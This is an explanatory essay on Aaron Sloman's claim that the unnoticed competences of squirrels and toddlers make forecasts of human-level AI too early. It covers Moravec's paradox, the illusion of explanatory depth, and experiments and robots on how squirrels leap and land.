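# Animal and child cognition as a measure of how hard artificial intelligence is

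## The argument about squirrels, children and artificial intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have usually compared machines with skilled adults, such as chess players, doctors and programmers. A few have compared them with animals and small children, and found the machines less impressive. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman made this comparison for decades. Taken together, his remarks amount to an argument that many people expect human-level AI too soon because they overlook how much a squirrel or a toddler can do. Human-level AI here means an AI system that can do the range of things people can do, including physical tasks such as climbing a ladder or packing a bag.

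In 2012 Sloman applied the comparison to a forecast by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose book chapter *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2012) suggested that history might converge around 2040. In a commentary printed after the chapter, Sloman wrote of "enormous gaps" between the abilities of machines and those of squirrels, nest-building birds, elephants, hunting mammals, apes and human toddlers. He saw no clear reason to believe that Schmidhuber's work would help close them.

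### Schmidhuber's forecast

Schmidhuber, who worked at the IDSIA laboratory in Lugano, had noticed that the major turning points of history seem to come at ever shorter intervals, each about half as long as the one before. He measured them in lifetimes of 80 years, counting back from 2040. Modern humans began to spread out of Africa 2^9 lifetimes before 2040, or about 41,000 years. Agriculture came 2^7 lifetimes before, writing 2^6, the first commercial computers one, and personal computers and the World Wide Web half of one. Intervals that keep halving add up to a finite total, so the series ends at a definite date, 2040, which Schmidhuber called the Omega point. He expected that by then, if chips kept improving at the usual rate, single machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined.

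Schmidhuber had his own doubts about the pattern. He pointed out that a historian in 1525 could have taken the printing press (around 1444), the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. He suggested that the pattern may only reflect that people remember recent events in finer detail. He also wrote that he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the Omega point, which might have drawn him to patterns that place it within his lifetime.

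Faster chips alone do not make a machine intelligent, but Schmidhuber was convinced that software would keep up with them. Some of his evidence was theoretical. Mathematicians had described general problem solvers that are provably optimal in one sense or another, though one of them cannot be computed and nobody had yet built a practical version of another. The rest came from neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths, example by example, until the network mostly gives the right answers. Schmidhuber listed seven first places that his laboratory's methods had won in international competitions since 2009. In one competition, on recognising traffic signs, his group's network made errors on 0.56% of the images, compared with an average of 1.16% for people. He also reported records on several benchmarks,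 which are standard tests for comparing systems. On the most famous, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate was down to 0.23%, about the same as a person's.

### Sloman's reply

In slides for a meeting of the Computer Conservation Society (2002), Sloman recalled taking a first degree in mathematics and physics at Cape Town in 1956 and then moving to Oxford. His 1962 thesis defended Immanuel Kant's view of mathematical knowledge, before he had heard of AI. He later held chairs in AI and cognitive science at Sussex and Birmingham, and he worked with the biologist Jackie Chappell on the evolution of intelligence, according to Ford (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence*. This background helps explain why his examples often discuss toddlers and Greek geometers together.

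In his commentary on Schmidhuber he did not dispute the competition results. He complained that they gave an outsider no feel for the tasks, or for whether the same techniques would "scale out" to other tasks. Reading handwriting did not interest him at all, because nothing makes a reading correct except what people say the character is. A network that learns to agree with human labels does not explain why the labels are right. (The complaint fits handwriting better than traffic signs. A stop sign is a stop sign whatever the labeller thinks.)

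Sloman's deeper objection was to the way Schmidhuber had set up the problem. In Schmidhuber's formulation a robot lives through a series of time steps. At each step t it receives a list of numbers x(t) from its surroundings, along with a reward r(t), and it puts out another list of numbers y(t) as its action. Its goal is to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | everything received and done up to t ]

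Here T is the last step and E stands for the expected value. Sloman saw this as a problem of data mining in a stream of numbers. An animal has eyes, ears, skin, muscles and a sense of balance, which all produce signals at once and at their own pace, and it deals with objects whose parts and relations change as it handles them. He could not see how the formula applied to this. As a claim about what the formula can cover, the objection is not very strong, since camera images and elbow angles are also numbers, and the time steps can be as short as anyone likes. But the formula does not specify how a learner uses those numbers to work out what an object's parts are and how they fit together, which was the ability Sloman cared about.

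He said that to change his mind he would need to see a robot that could assemble a model crane from Meccano parts after seeing a picture of it. He also wanted to see performances in mathematics, science, engineering, music, toy puzzles or language that people would commend in an outstanding school pupil or university student, each with a detailed account of how the machine did it. He proposed a meeting at which people inside and outside machine learning would agree on a set of challenges and later judge the progress together. He wrote that none of the machine learning researchers he had pointed to his problems had come back with anything to demonstrate.

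### Competence and success on a task

These requests depend on a distinction between succeeding at one particular task and having a competence, a general ability that carries over to new cases. Sloman had already shown what he meant by this distinction in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*. These notes grew out of discussions in the early 2000s about how to measure progress towards a robot with many of the abilities of a child aged two to five. The director of DARPA, the US military's research agency, had asked for metrics, and Sloman offered short film scripts.

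In the simplest example, a child wants a box from a high shelf. A ladder is already in the right place, and the child climbs up, takes the box and climbs down. An engineer could program a robot to carry out exactly that sequence successfully. Sloman then varies the task. The ladder is too far to one side, or it is lying on the floor at the other end of the room. Someone asks the child on the ladder what the climbing is for, and "to get the box" is a sensible answer, but "to get to the top of the ladder" is not. In another variation, the child has only rungs, rails and a mallet. The child puts the ladder together but refuses to climb it because the rungs fit loosely, and suggests nails or glue.

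A child who copes with all of this has a competence. Sloman wanted several hundred or even thousands of such scripts, and a robot that could handle them without separate programming or training for each one. As far as he knew, no robot then in existence could have handled the scripts in which it must also explain itself. He thought his ladder scenes left a lot out, since they contain no sand, mud or wire, nobody bargains, and nothing moves except the children and what they carry.

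The same question applies to AI benchmarks. A high score shows that a system succeeds on the test items. To show competence, the system must also do well when the setup of the task changes.

### What people fail to notice

The 2012 commentary identifies the gaps but does not explain why other people had missed them. Sloman's explanation is in his other writings. In *A New Approach to Philosophy of Mathematics*, Sloman (2008) described a child who walks along a row of houses, turns round, and passes the same houses in reverse order. The child at first only notices that this happens, and later sees that it must happen. Sloman was collecting examples of this change, which he believed AI researchers and developmental psychologists, with the possible exception of Jean Piaget, had "largely ignored".

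Sloman still held this view nine years later. In *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics*, a 2017 conference paper, he wrote that funders were spending large sums in the hope that more training on more data would close the gaps, while the research dealt with only some of the relevant competences. In his earlier notes on the robot child, he had used the phrase "ontological blindness" to mean failing to see something because one lacks the concepts to describe it.

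There is less evidence that Sloman thought this blindness makes people optimistic. *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again* (Sloman, 2006) recalls that AI had attracted "extravagant predictions" which did not come true. He thought researchers misdiagnosed the failure each time. They put it down to using the wrong tools, forms of representation or mechanisms, and a new fashion began. A natural reading is that they should have blamed their poor grasp of what they were trying to reproduce, which would fit everything else he wrote. According to *What We Cut from Education*, an account by the blogger luccogzest of an interview Sloman gave in Oxford, he thought that anyone who considers ten to fifteen years of education enough for groundbreaking work on the mind is underestimating the problem. That remark is about training scientists, though, and includes no predicted dates.

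### The argument in four steps

The following version therefore draws on several of Sloman's texts, none of which sets out the whole chain:

1. Animals and young children have sophisticated competences.
2. Many people who forecast AI do not notice these competences.
3. Human-level AI requires these competences, or something equally hard to build.
4. So those people's forecasts of human-level AI come too early.

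The conclusion depends on all three statements before it. If any of them is false, the abilities of squirrels and toddlers are not a reason to think the forecasts are too early, though the forecasts may still be too early for another reason, such as a shortage of chips or money.

An animal can do something impressive by following a simple rule that happens to work in its usual surroundings, so an impressive feat alone doesn't show that animals or children have sophisticated competences. If most of the well-known cases depend on such rules, the gap between animals and machines is smaller than it looks. Only experiments that change the surroundings, much as Sloman did when he moved his ladder, can show whether they do.

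Sloman gives little evidence for his claim that forecasters do not notice what animals and young children can do. He reported his impression of psychologists and AI researchers, and did not check what a sample of forecasters had considered. It is unclear whether the claim fits Schmidhuber, who had certainly noticed babies. His chapter describes how they run small experiments with their eyes, fingers and tongues, and get bored both by what they already understand and by what they cannot understand at all. Since 1990 his group had been building programs on this principle, which earn a reward whenever they find a new regularity in their experience. But Schmidhuber was interested in how babies learn, whereas Sloman was asking about the things a toddler can already do, which Schmidhuber may still have overlooked.

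Much of the disagreement is about whether human-level AI needs these competences, which depends on how human-level AI is defined. Around the time of Sloman's commentary, Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts about when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics and similar work. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, so Schmidhuber's 2040 was fairly ordinary. An AI system could meet Kruel's definition and be unable to climb a ladder. Sloman, however, thought that the mathematics people teach and study almost certainly cannot be understood apart from competences we share with many other species, above all in dealing with shapes and spaces. On his view, a machine without a crow's competences would also lack something that mathematicians need. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are directly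 relevant to this claim.

The words "or something equally hard" make the claim easier to defend but harder to test. A machine might reach human-level science by a route no animal took, and that route might be just as difficult, but somebody would have to show that it is. Moravec's paradox suggests that how hard a task is for people or for evolution is a poor guide to how hard it is for an engineer. Engineers found it easier to get computers to do adult reasoning tasks than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

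In his 1984 essay *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman argued that researchers should chart a space of many possible designs, with many differences between them, instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that do not. In such a space, a squirrel is not a stage on the way to a human being, and a machine can be far ahead of people in one respect while lacking something that every squirrel has.

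The argument also assumes that a hard problem will be solved late. Overlooking what toddlers can do makes a forecast too early only if the forecast rests on a judgement of how much work remains. Schmidhuber's did so only in part, since he reached the year 2040 by extending a trend. Hard problems are also sometimes solved quickly. In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, who also replied to Schmidhuber, wrote that toddlers were "vastly more eloquent than any machine". The best conversational AI at the time, they wrote, was Apple's Siri, and they promised to take notice when a computer could debate them in real time without being idiotic. About ten years later the public was talking to large language models. A large language model is a neural network that learns from great quantities of text to predict the next word, as the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human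 brain* explains. Such models now debate fluently on almost any subject, so the gap in eloquence, though real in 2012, was a poor guide to how long it would last.

The argument is that artificial intelligence is hard, not that it is impossible. Sloman expressly did not claim that anyone could build a convincing replica of a human child within the next few decades, but he was planning a research project in that direction, which would make little sense if he thought it could never be done. His 2017 paper makes a stronger-sounding claim, that learning from statistics cannot discover what is necessarily true, but this would rule out only one kind of mechanism. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has listed seven ways of thinking that lead to mistaken predictions about AI and robots, has similarly argued that human-level AI is possible in principle but much further off than pundits say.

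## Why everyday abilities are easy to overlook

Most people have seen a toddler climb onto a chair and a squirrel run along a fence, but Sloman believed that AI forecasters overlook what these creatures can do. If he was right, a likely reason is that people do similar things so easily that they do not notice there is anything to explain.

### How a skill becomes invisible

A learner driver has to think about the clutch, but after a year of practice the skill is automatic and the driver can change gear while arguing with a passenger. An automatic process is fast, starts without deliberate attention and uses little working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Deliberate reasoning uses much more. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an experiment in which people solved reasoning problems while remembering a pattern of dots. They got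 16% right when the memory task was light and 3% when it was heavy. People can keep their balance and recognise their friends while thinking about much more than a pattern of dots.

Other skills were automatic before we could notice them. Nobody remembers learning to see that a table is nearer than the wall behind it. This ability comes partly from evolution and partly from early experience, and psychologists still dispute the proportions. Most people probably underestimate evolution's role, since *Is Empiricism Innate?* found that people prefer to attribute human knowledge to learning.

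People can observe very little of a mental process once it is automatic. They see a cup, but not how their minds separated it from the table. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and that people notice simple processes that go wrong more than complex ones that work flawlessly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. Few cyclists, for example, could explain that they stay upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling.

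Many people cannot say how a bicycle is put together. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people where the chain goes, over a quarter chose wrongly in one study and 43% in another, according to NPR Illinois (2015). Some wrong answers had the chain running around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. People with more cycling expertise did better but still made mistakes.

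Someone who cannot observe how a task gets done has to judge its difficulty by other signs, and effort is an obvious one. Research on memory supports this. Gaviria and Corredor explain that people estimate what they know partly from how easily their thoughts come, not by searching their whole memory.

Adults seem to judge children in a similar way. In *Does the public know what researchers know?*, psychologists asked adults what preschoolers can do when learning words, and how difficult each task seemed. For two of the three groups of tasks, adults whose guesses disagreed with the research rated the tasks as harder than other adults did. They probably overlooked children's abilities because the tasks looked hard. Sloman was worried about tasks that look easy, but in both cases how hard a task felt was a poor guide.

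Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017) asked people which parts of the mind science could ever explain. People were more doubtful about things they can observe in themselves, such as feeling empathy, than about reaching for an object. Apparently, people assume that a process they don't consciously experience is a simple mechanism that an engineer could copy.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how people misjudge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and then rated their understanding again.

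The ratings fell, in two of the studies by an average of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a moderate effect. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

The weaker result for procedures doesn't necessarily contradict Sloman's claim, even though climbing a ladder is also a procedure. People may know well which steps they take and still have no idea how their eyes and hands carry them out. A recipe for pasta, for example, leaves out how to grip the pan or judge the distance to the sink.

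Part of the drop in ratings may also be a general loss of confidence, rather than the discovery of a particular gap. In the three experiments of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms.

People overestimate how well they understand other people's thinking, just as they do with zips. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Others had to explain the process first, and their ratings were 3.22 and 3.03, so the gap nearly disappeared. The results for recruiters and radiologists were similar.

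Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to projection, the assumption that others think as we do. When participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, the drop after explaining shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. The illusion may therefore be weaker for squirrels than for toddlers, since squirrels are so obviously different from us, but the experiments did not include animals.

### Moravec's paradox

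In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec applied the general point about effortless skills to machines. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests and at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the skills of a one-year-old. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. He wrote that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". An old skill has been through far more rounds of selection than a new one, so it works better, feels easier and is harder for an engineer to reproduce. Abstract thought feels hard because we are still bad at it, and he did not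 think it was "all that intrinsically difficult".

The observation can be true even if the explanation is wrong. Checkers may really have been easier for computers than walking, for reasons unrelated to how old each skill is.

### Does evolution's labour measure an engineer's difficulty?

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines an argument for optimism about AI used by Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument is that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do the same before long. Much of the paper's analysis also applies to Moravec's explanation of his paradox, because both treat evolutionary history as a measure of difficulty.

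Much of that history is irrelevant to engineers. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to recreate the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection also acted on things like immune systems, and the process was never directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. An engineer could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. An estimate this uncertain is of very little use for predicting how long the engineering will take.

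A less obvious problem is the observation selection effect, which arises when only observers for whom things turned out a certain way can see the evidence. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on nearly every planet with life, or on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. The fact that it evolved on Earth therefore does not by itself show that this was easy.

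The same effect distorts how long each stage appears to have taken. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has to open five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Everyone who tries gets one hour, and you hear only about those who open all five. In one such success the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and nobody could tell from these times which lock was hardest. If one lock took a million years on average, it would still take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful attempts.

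Moravec's billion years are the history of a lineage in which intelligence did evolve, so abstract thought may have arrived late and quickly by luck rather than because it is easy. Hanson's model limits how much luck this could involve. A step is hard in this model if it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable, and at most one very hard step is likely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were several hard steps, most of them probably came earlier, which gives Moravec some support.

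Other animals provide evidence that the selection effect does not bias. Our existence guarantees that whatever human intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors, but it does not guarantee that crows would be clever. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the reasoning with echolocation, the use of echoes to find things. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

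The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and the line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Yet octopuses and crows both came to use tools. So once nervous systems existed, such abilities probably did not require great luck to evolve, which counts against using them as evidence that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to produce. They could still be very hard to engineer, since evolution can produce something reliably and still take hundreds of millions of years. A crow's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program cannot be extended to other work.

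These inferences assume that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. Some philosophers add a rule that favours theories on which more observers exist. That rule makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, whatever the fossils show. Many people would consider this a reason to distrust the rule.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies that she thought make AI researchers' predictions overconfident. The first is to treat success on a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. The second is to assume that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The third is to use "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND, and then believe the label. The fourth is to assume that intelligence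 is all in the brain and that the body hardly matters.

The belief about easy and hard things is closest to Sloman's complaint. A summary of one of Mitchell's talks, in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), describes the mistake as assuming that what is easy for us is easy "in some objective sense". Her paper gives examples from well-known researchers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, held that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, said that AI could probably automate, now or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Researchers at Google DeepMind called the board game Go one of the "most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which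 children play, was much harder for AI.

Ng's rule looks more accurate now than it did in 2021, at least for recognising pictures and speech. Mitchell's list of the hardest challenges for machines included carrying on a conversation, and chatbots could do that fluently within two years.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that the paradox itself is wrong, or at least unproven. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. A proper test would plot many tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers talk mostly about two of the four possible combinations:

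| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices |

Tasks can be sorted into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. If 400 tasks were split evenly among these groups, knowing how hard a task is for people would tell you nothing about how hard it is for AI. But tasks that are easy for both attract little attention because programmers solve them every day, and tasks that are hard for both offer hardly any progress to discuss. If you leave out those two groups, the remaining 200 tasks fit Moravec's paradox perfectly, since each is easy for people and hard for AI or the reverse. Brooks's account of early AI supports the suspicion that researchers chose tasks selectively. He recalled that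 they took intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard ability with a long evolutionary past until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, and much of the delay was due to a lack of suitable chips. He also suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that a machine could learn without all the abilities that underlie it, which is close to Sloman's view of mathematics. He calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 count against this, at least in mathematics, but a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan allows that machines may do well where checking is quick and reliable.

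His point about sampling is good, and it makes the paradox nearly useless for predicting which abilities machines will gain next. It weakens Sloman's argument much less. If we can't infer how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for people, then it is still a mistake to judge by how hard the task feels to us.

Some evidence comes from tasks that AI researchers did not choose. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to its difficulty for ChatGPT. The study covers one old model and one school subject, but the result fits Narayanan's full table rather than the reversal that the paradox describes.

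Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Both groups expected more failures on the problems that people find hard. The relationship was about half as strong for ChatGPT as for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), but for ChatGPT it should have been close to zero. Participants also raised their expectations more after seeing a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. Anyone who reasons this way and sees a computer prove a difficult theorem will expect it to do easy things too.

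The way an AI was presented affected how willing people were to rely on it. In a smaller experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. At the end, 34% of those whose AI had a name and a chatty manner wanted to use it for everything, including the problems people were better at, compared with 15% of those who were shown the same AI as a "black box".

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, and continue to expect this after seeing evidence that they are not. Mitchell's recent essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, explains that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but current AI systems can do very well at advanced mathematics and still fail at a primary school problem.

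### What is known about forecasters

None of these experiments tested how AI forecasters judge what a squirrel or a toddler can do. The participants were mostly students or members of the public, and experts may be better at this, or wrong in other ways. The evidence about experts is mainly Mitchell's collection of quotations. Simon is the best example for Sloman's argument, since Simon dismissed fast perception and predicted in the 1960s that machines would do any human work within twenty years. But this does not show that dismissing perception led him to the prediction.

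Some AI researchers do recognize that everyday abilities are hard. Mitchell writes that the four fallacies are well known in the AI community, although she thinks experts still fall for them. Narayanan complains that researchers repeat Moravec's paradox as a fact and expect slow progress in robotics because of it. Those researchers may even exaggerate the difficulty.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell says that most people in AI have treated the body, inner drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. If she is right, they decided that these things do not matter rather than overlooking them. Moravec saw as clearly as anyone how hard perception and movement are, and he still expected human-level AI within this century.

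Rozenblit and Keil's method could help settle the matter. Forecasters would give a date for human-level AI, try to explain step by step how a child gets a box down from a high shelf, and then give a date again. A second group would instead explain how a zip works, to check whether any failed explanation makes people more cautious.

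## How squirrels leap, store food and find it again

Explaining step by step how a squirrel gets from one tree to the next is about as hard as explaining how a child gets a box down from a shelf, but biologists and engineers have found part of the answer. They have also tested how squirrels find buried nuts and open puzzle boxes. For each ability, it is useful to ask what information reaches the squirrel, what its brain has to work out, and what the squirrel then does. Experiments in which researchers changed the set-up are the most informative.

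### Choosing where to jump

A squirrel walking along a branch towards the next tree has to decide when to jump. The further it goes from the trunk, the narrower the gap becomes, but the branch also bends more and absorbs more of its push.

The width of the gap determines how fast the squirrel must take off. To cross a distance d and land at the same height, a jumper needs a speed of at least

v = √(g × d)

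where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. This minimum applies to a take-off at 45 degrees, and at any other angle the jumper has to go faster. For one metre the formula gives 3.1 metres per second. The energy required is proportional to the distance, so a fox squirrel weighing 730 grams needs about 3.6 joules for one metre and half of that for half a metre. (A real squirrel can manage with slightly less, since it reaches forward with its front legs and its body does not have to fly the whole distance.)

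The bending of the branch changes much faster. On a branch of even thickness, a foothold twice as far from the trunk sinks eight times as far under the same push. Suppose the squirrel pushes with 30 newtons, about four times its weight, at a spot that sinks 1.5 centimetres. Bending the branch then takes about 0.2 joules. Twice as far out, the spot sinks 12 centimetres and the bending takes 1.8 joules, half as much as the one-metre leap. The squirrel gets some of this energy back only if the branch springs up again before its feet leave.

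In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling* (2021), Hunt, Jinn and colleagues studied how wild fox squirrels deal with this trade-off. They built a magnetic climbing wall with launch pads and artificial branches, and wheeled it into the woods several times a week over three summers, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Squirrel Parkour?* (2021). Three of the branches were equally thick but differed in flexibility, so a squirrel could not see how much each would bend and presumably had to feel it with its feet.

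On the stiffest branch, some squirrels walked so far out that the remaining gap was less than a body length, and they could reach across without jumping. On more flexible branches they jumped earlier, across gaps of more than three body lengths.

Hunt and colleagues described these choices with a formula that adds a penalty for gap distance to a penalty for branch flexibility, and predicts that the squirrel will jump from the point where the total is lowest. With equal weights, the predictions were off by 1.16 body lengths on average. Letting the weights differ reduced the error to 0.31 body lengths, and flexibility then counted 6.2 times as much as distance.

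This does not show that squirrels calculate trade-offs, because a squirrel that walked out until the branch bent by a certain amount, and then jumped, would behave in much the same way. The squirrels also jumped from a range of places on each branch, so they seem to have looked for a good enough spot rather than the best one.

The researchers then made five squirrels jump from a thin steel beam, 2.9 times as flexible as any spot squirrels had jumped from before. The first landings were off by as much as half a body length, but no squirrel fell on any attempt. Over five attempts the squirrels improved, mainly by changing their take-off speed rather than their angle.

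Five attempts is very few, but these squirrels already knew how to leap. Hunt and colleagues describe this kind of learning as recalibrating an existing skill, which is a much smaller task than learning to jump from scratch. The squirrels also took part voluntarily and could refuse any leap.

When the researchers varied the distance and height of the landing perch, the squirrels began to use the wall of the apparatus, which nobody had intended as part of the course. In mid-leap they rolled towards the wall, pushed off it with their feet and continued to the perch. They never did this on half-metre leaps, but on one-metre leaps they did it every time when the perch was level or low, and 74% of the time when it was high.

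The squirrels used the wall mostly as a brake. A squirrel that reached the wall 1 metre per second faster lost about 0.86 metres per second more there, which nearly cancelled the difference in speed between fast and slow jumps. Braking against the wall is what psychologists call an affordance, an action that an object or surface makes possible for a particular creature. A squirrel can use a vertical board this way because of its claws, weight and speed, so to recognise the opportunity it needs information about its own body as well as the board.

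### Landing

Squirrels cannot wrap their feet around a branch as monkeys can, but when they leap to one they usually stop on top of it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how they do this in *Free-ranging squirrels perform stable, above-branch landings by balancing using leg force*. The team put a force sensor under a wooden rod about two centimetres thick and filmed four female fox squirrels at 500 frames per second. After three to five weeks of training with peanuts, the squirrels made 60 successful landings across gaps of 50, 75 and 100 centimetres.

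On the longest leaps, the squirrels reached the rod at 2.8 metres per second. The force on the rod peaked at 4.3 times the squirrel's weight within about 22 milliseconds. The hind feet landed 68 milliseconds after the front feet, by which time the front legs had absorbed most of the landing's energy. Across all the gaps, the front legs absorbed about 88% of it.

Once the front feet hold the branch, the body starts to rotate around it. How strongly it rotates depends on its angular momentum, which for each kilogram of squirrel is

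L = r × v × sin(θ)

Here r is the distance from the branch to the body's centre of gravity, v is the speed, and θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the line from the centre of gravity to the branch. If the squirrel flies straight towards the branch, θ is zero and its motion doesn't swing the body up. A squirrel with too little angular momentum drops back and hangs underneath the branch, and one with too much goes over the top. On 50-centimetre leaps θ was about 12 degrees. On one-metre leaps it was only about 4 degrees, so although the squirrels were travelling much faster, their angular momentum was half as large.

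A squirrel can still correct an inaccurate jump after its front feet have touched the branch. If it has jumped too short, it pushes less with its front legs. The legs fold and bring the body closer to the branch, so the squirrel rotates faster, as a spinning skater does with arms pulled in, and the rotation carries it up. If it has jumped too far, it pushes harder, which keeps the body further away and slows the rotation. The feet also twist against the branch, backwards or forwards as needed. Lee and colleagues found both patterns in their measurements, though they could not tell whether the squirrels' foot muscles add to the twist. Some of the correction may come from the shape and friction of the foot, without control by the brain.

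### Robots that leap like squirrels

Lee and colleagues drew their explanation of how squirrels land from a robot. Engineers at the University of California, Berkeley built Salto, a small one-legged machine, in 2016. Its developer Justin Yim told Ackerman (2020) that at first they had to tune its movements by hand for every jump. A better balance controller then let it land on a chosen spot on flat ground. For its first leaps between branches, the engineers gave it a gripper and a way to adjust the force of its leg on landing.

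The robot Salto leapt from one plastic pipe to another 30 times. It caught the second pipe 25 times, according to Science News' *A hopping robot shows off its squirrel-like skills*, but it mostly swung over or under the pipe and balanced upright twice. Squirrels sometimes swing around their perch too, so it is fairer to compare their record of no falls with Salto's 25 catches than with its two upright landings. Yim said the robot was "definitely not able to do what a squirrel can do just yet".

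The robot Salto had to solve only part of the squirrel's problem. Its engineers wrote the balance strategy themselves, using a mathematical model of landing. *Yim's jumping robot inspired by squirrels' branch-to-branch leaping technique* (Parks, 2025) explains that a spinning wheel inside Salto turns the body one way by accelerating the other way, much as people on a tightrope wave their arms. The gripper contributes hardly any twisting force, so the wheel and the leg have to do the balancing. In the data that Yim (2025) published with *Monopedal robot branch-to-branch leaping and landing inspired by squirrel balance control*, the robot's own sensors provide joint angles, rotation and acceleration, but no images. A motion-capture system in the laboratory tracked its position. Salto did not have to find a branch, judge how much it would bend or notice that a nearby wall might be useful.

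In Yim's simplified models, the balance strategy of adding control of leg force to the usual methods widened the range of angular momentum from which the robot could balance by 230%, and the squirrel's range by 470%. So the engineers understood this part of the leap well enough to build it, though the result was unreliable.

Robots have since improved at other parts of the problem. *Pinto* (2024) describes an earlier machine that could jump onto a tree trunk and cling to the bark, but usually failed because it could not correct its jump. *Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot* (Xu and Hawkes, September 2026) presents a 290-gram robot that bounds up a vertical wall, with all its feet off the wall for part of each stride. It climbs 0.375 metres, almost two body lengths, per second. A computer program searched for the best limb lengths, weights and movements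 together, and produced a design in about three hours.

The wall was covered in carpet because carpet is easy to grip. The motors follow a planned movement without feedback about how the jump is going. Xu and Hawkes write that squirrel-like agility in trees remains an open challenge.

Robots already have enough jumping power, but they still can't combine perceiving a foothold, choosing a jump, correcting it and being ready for the next one. *A Long-Legged, Direct-Drive Monopedal Robot Achieves Exceptional Jump Height* (Na and Yim, 2026) describes a 281-gram robot that reached 7.6 metres, six times as high as Salto. The paper also cites a spring-driven machine that reached 32 metres but takes about two minutes to rewind. Na and Yim tested vertical and tilted jumps outdoors, but not landings on branches.

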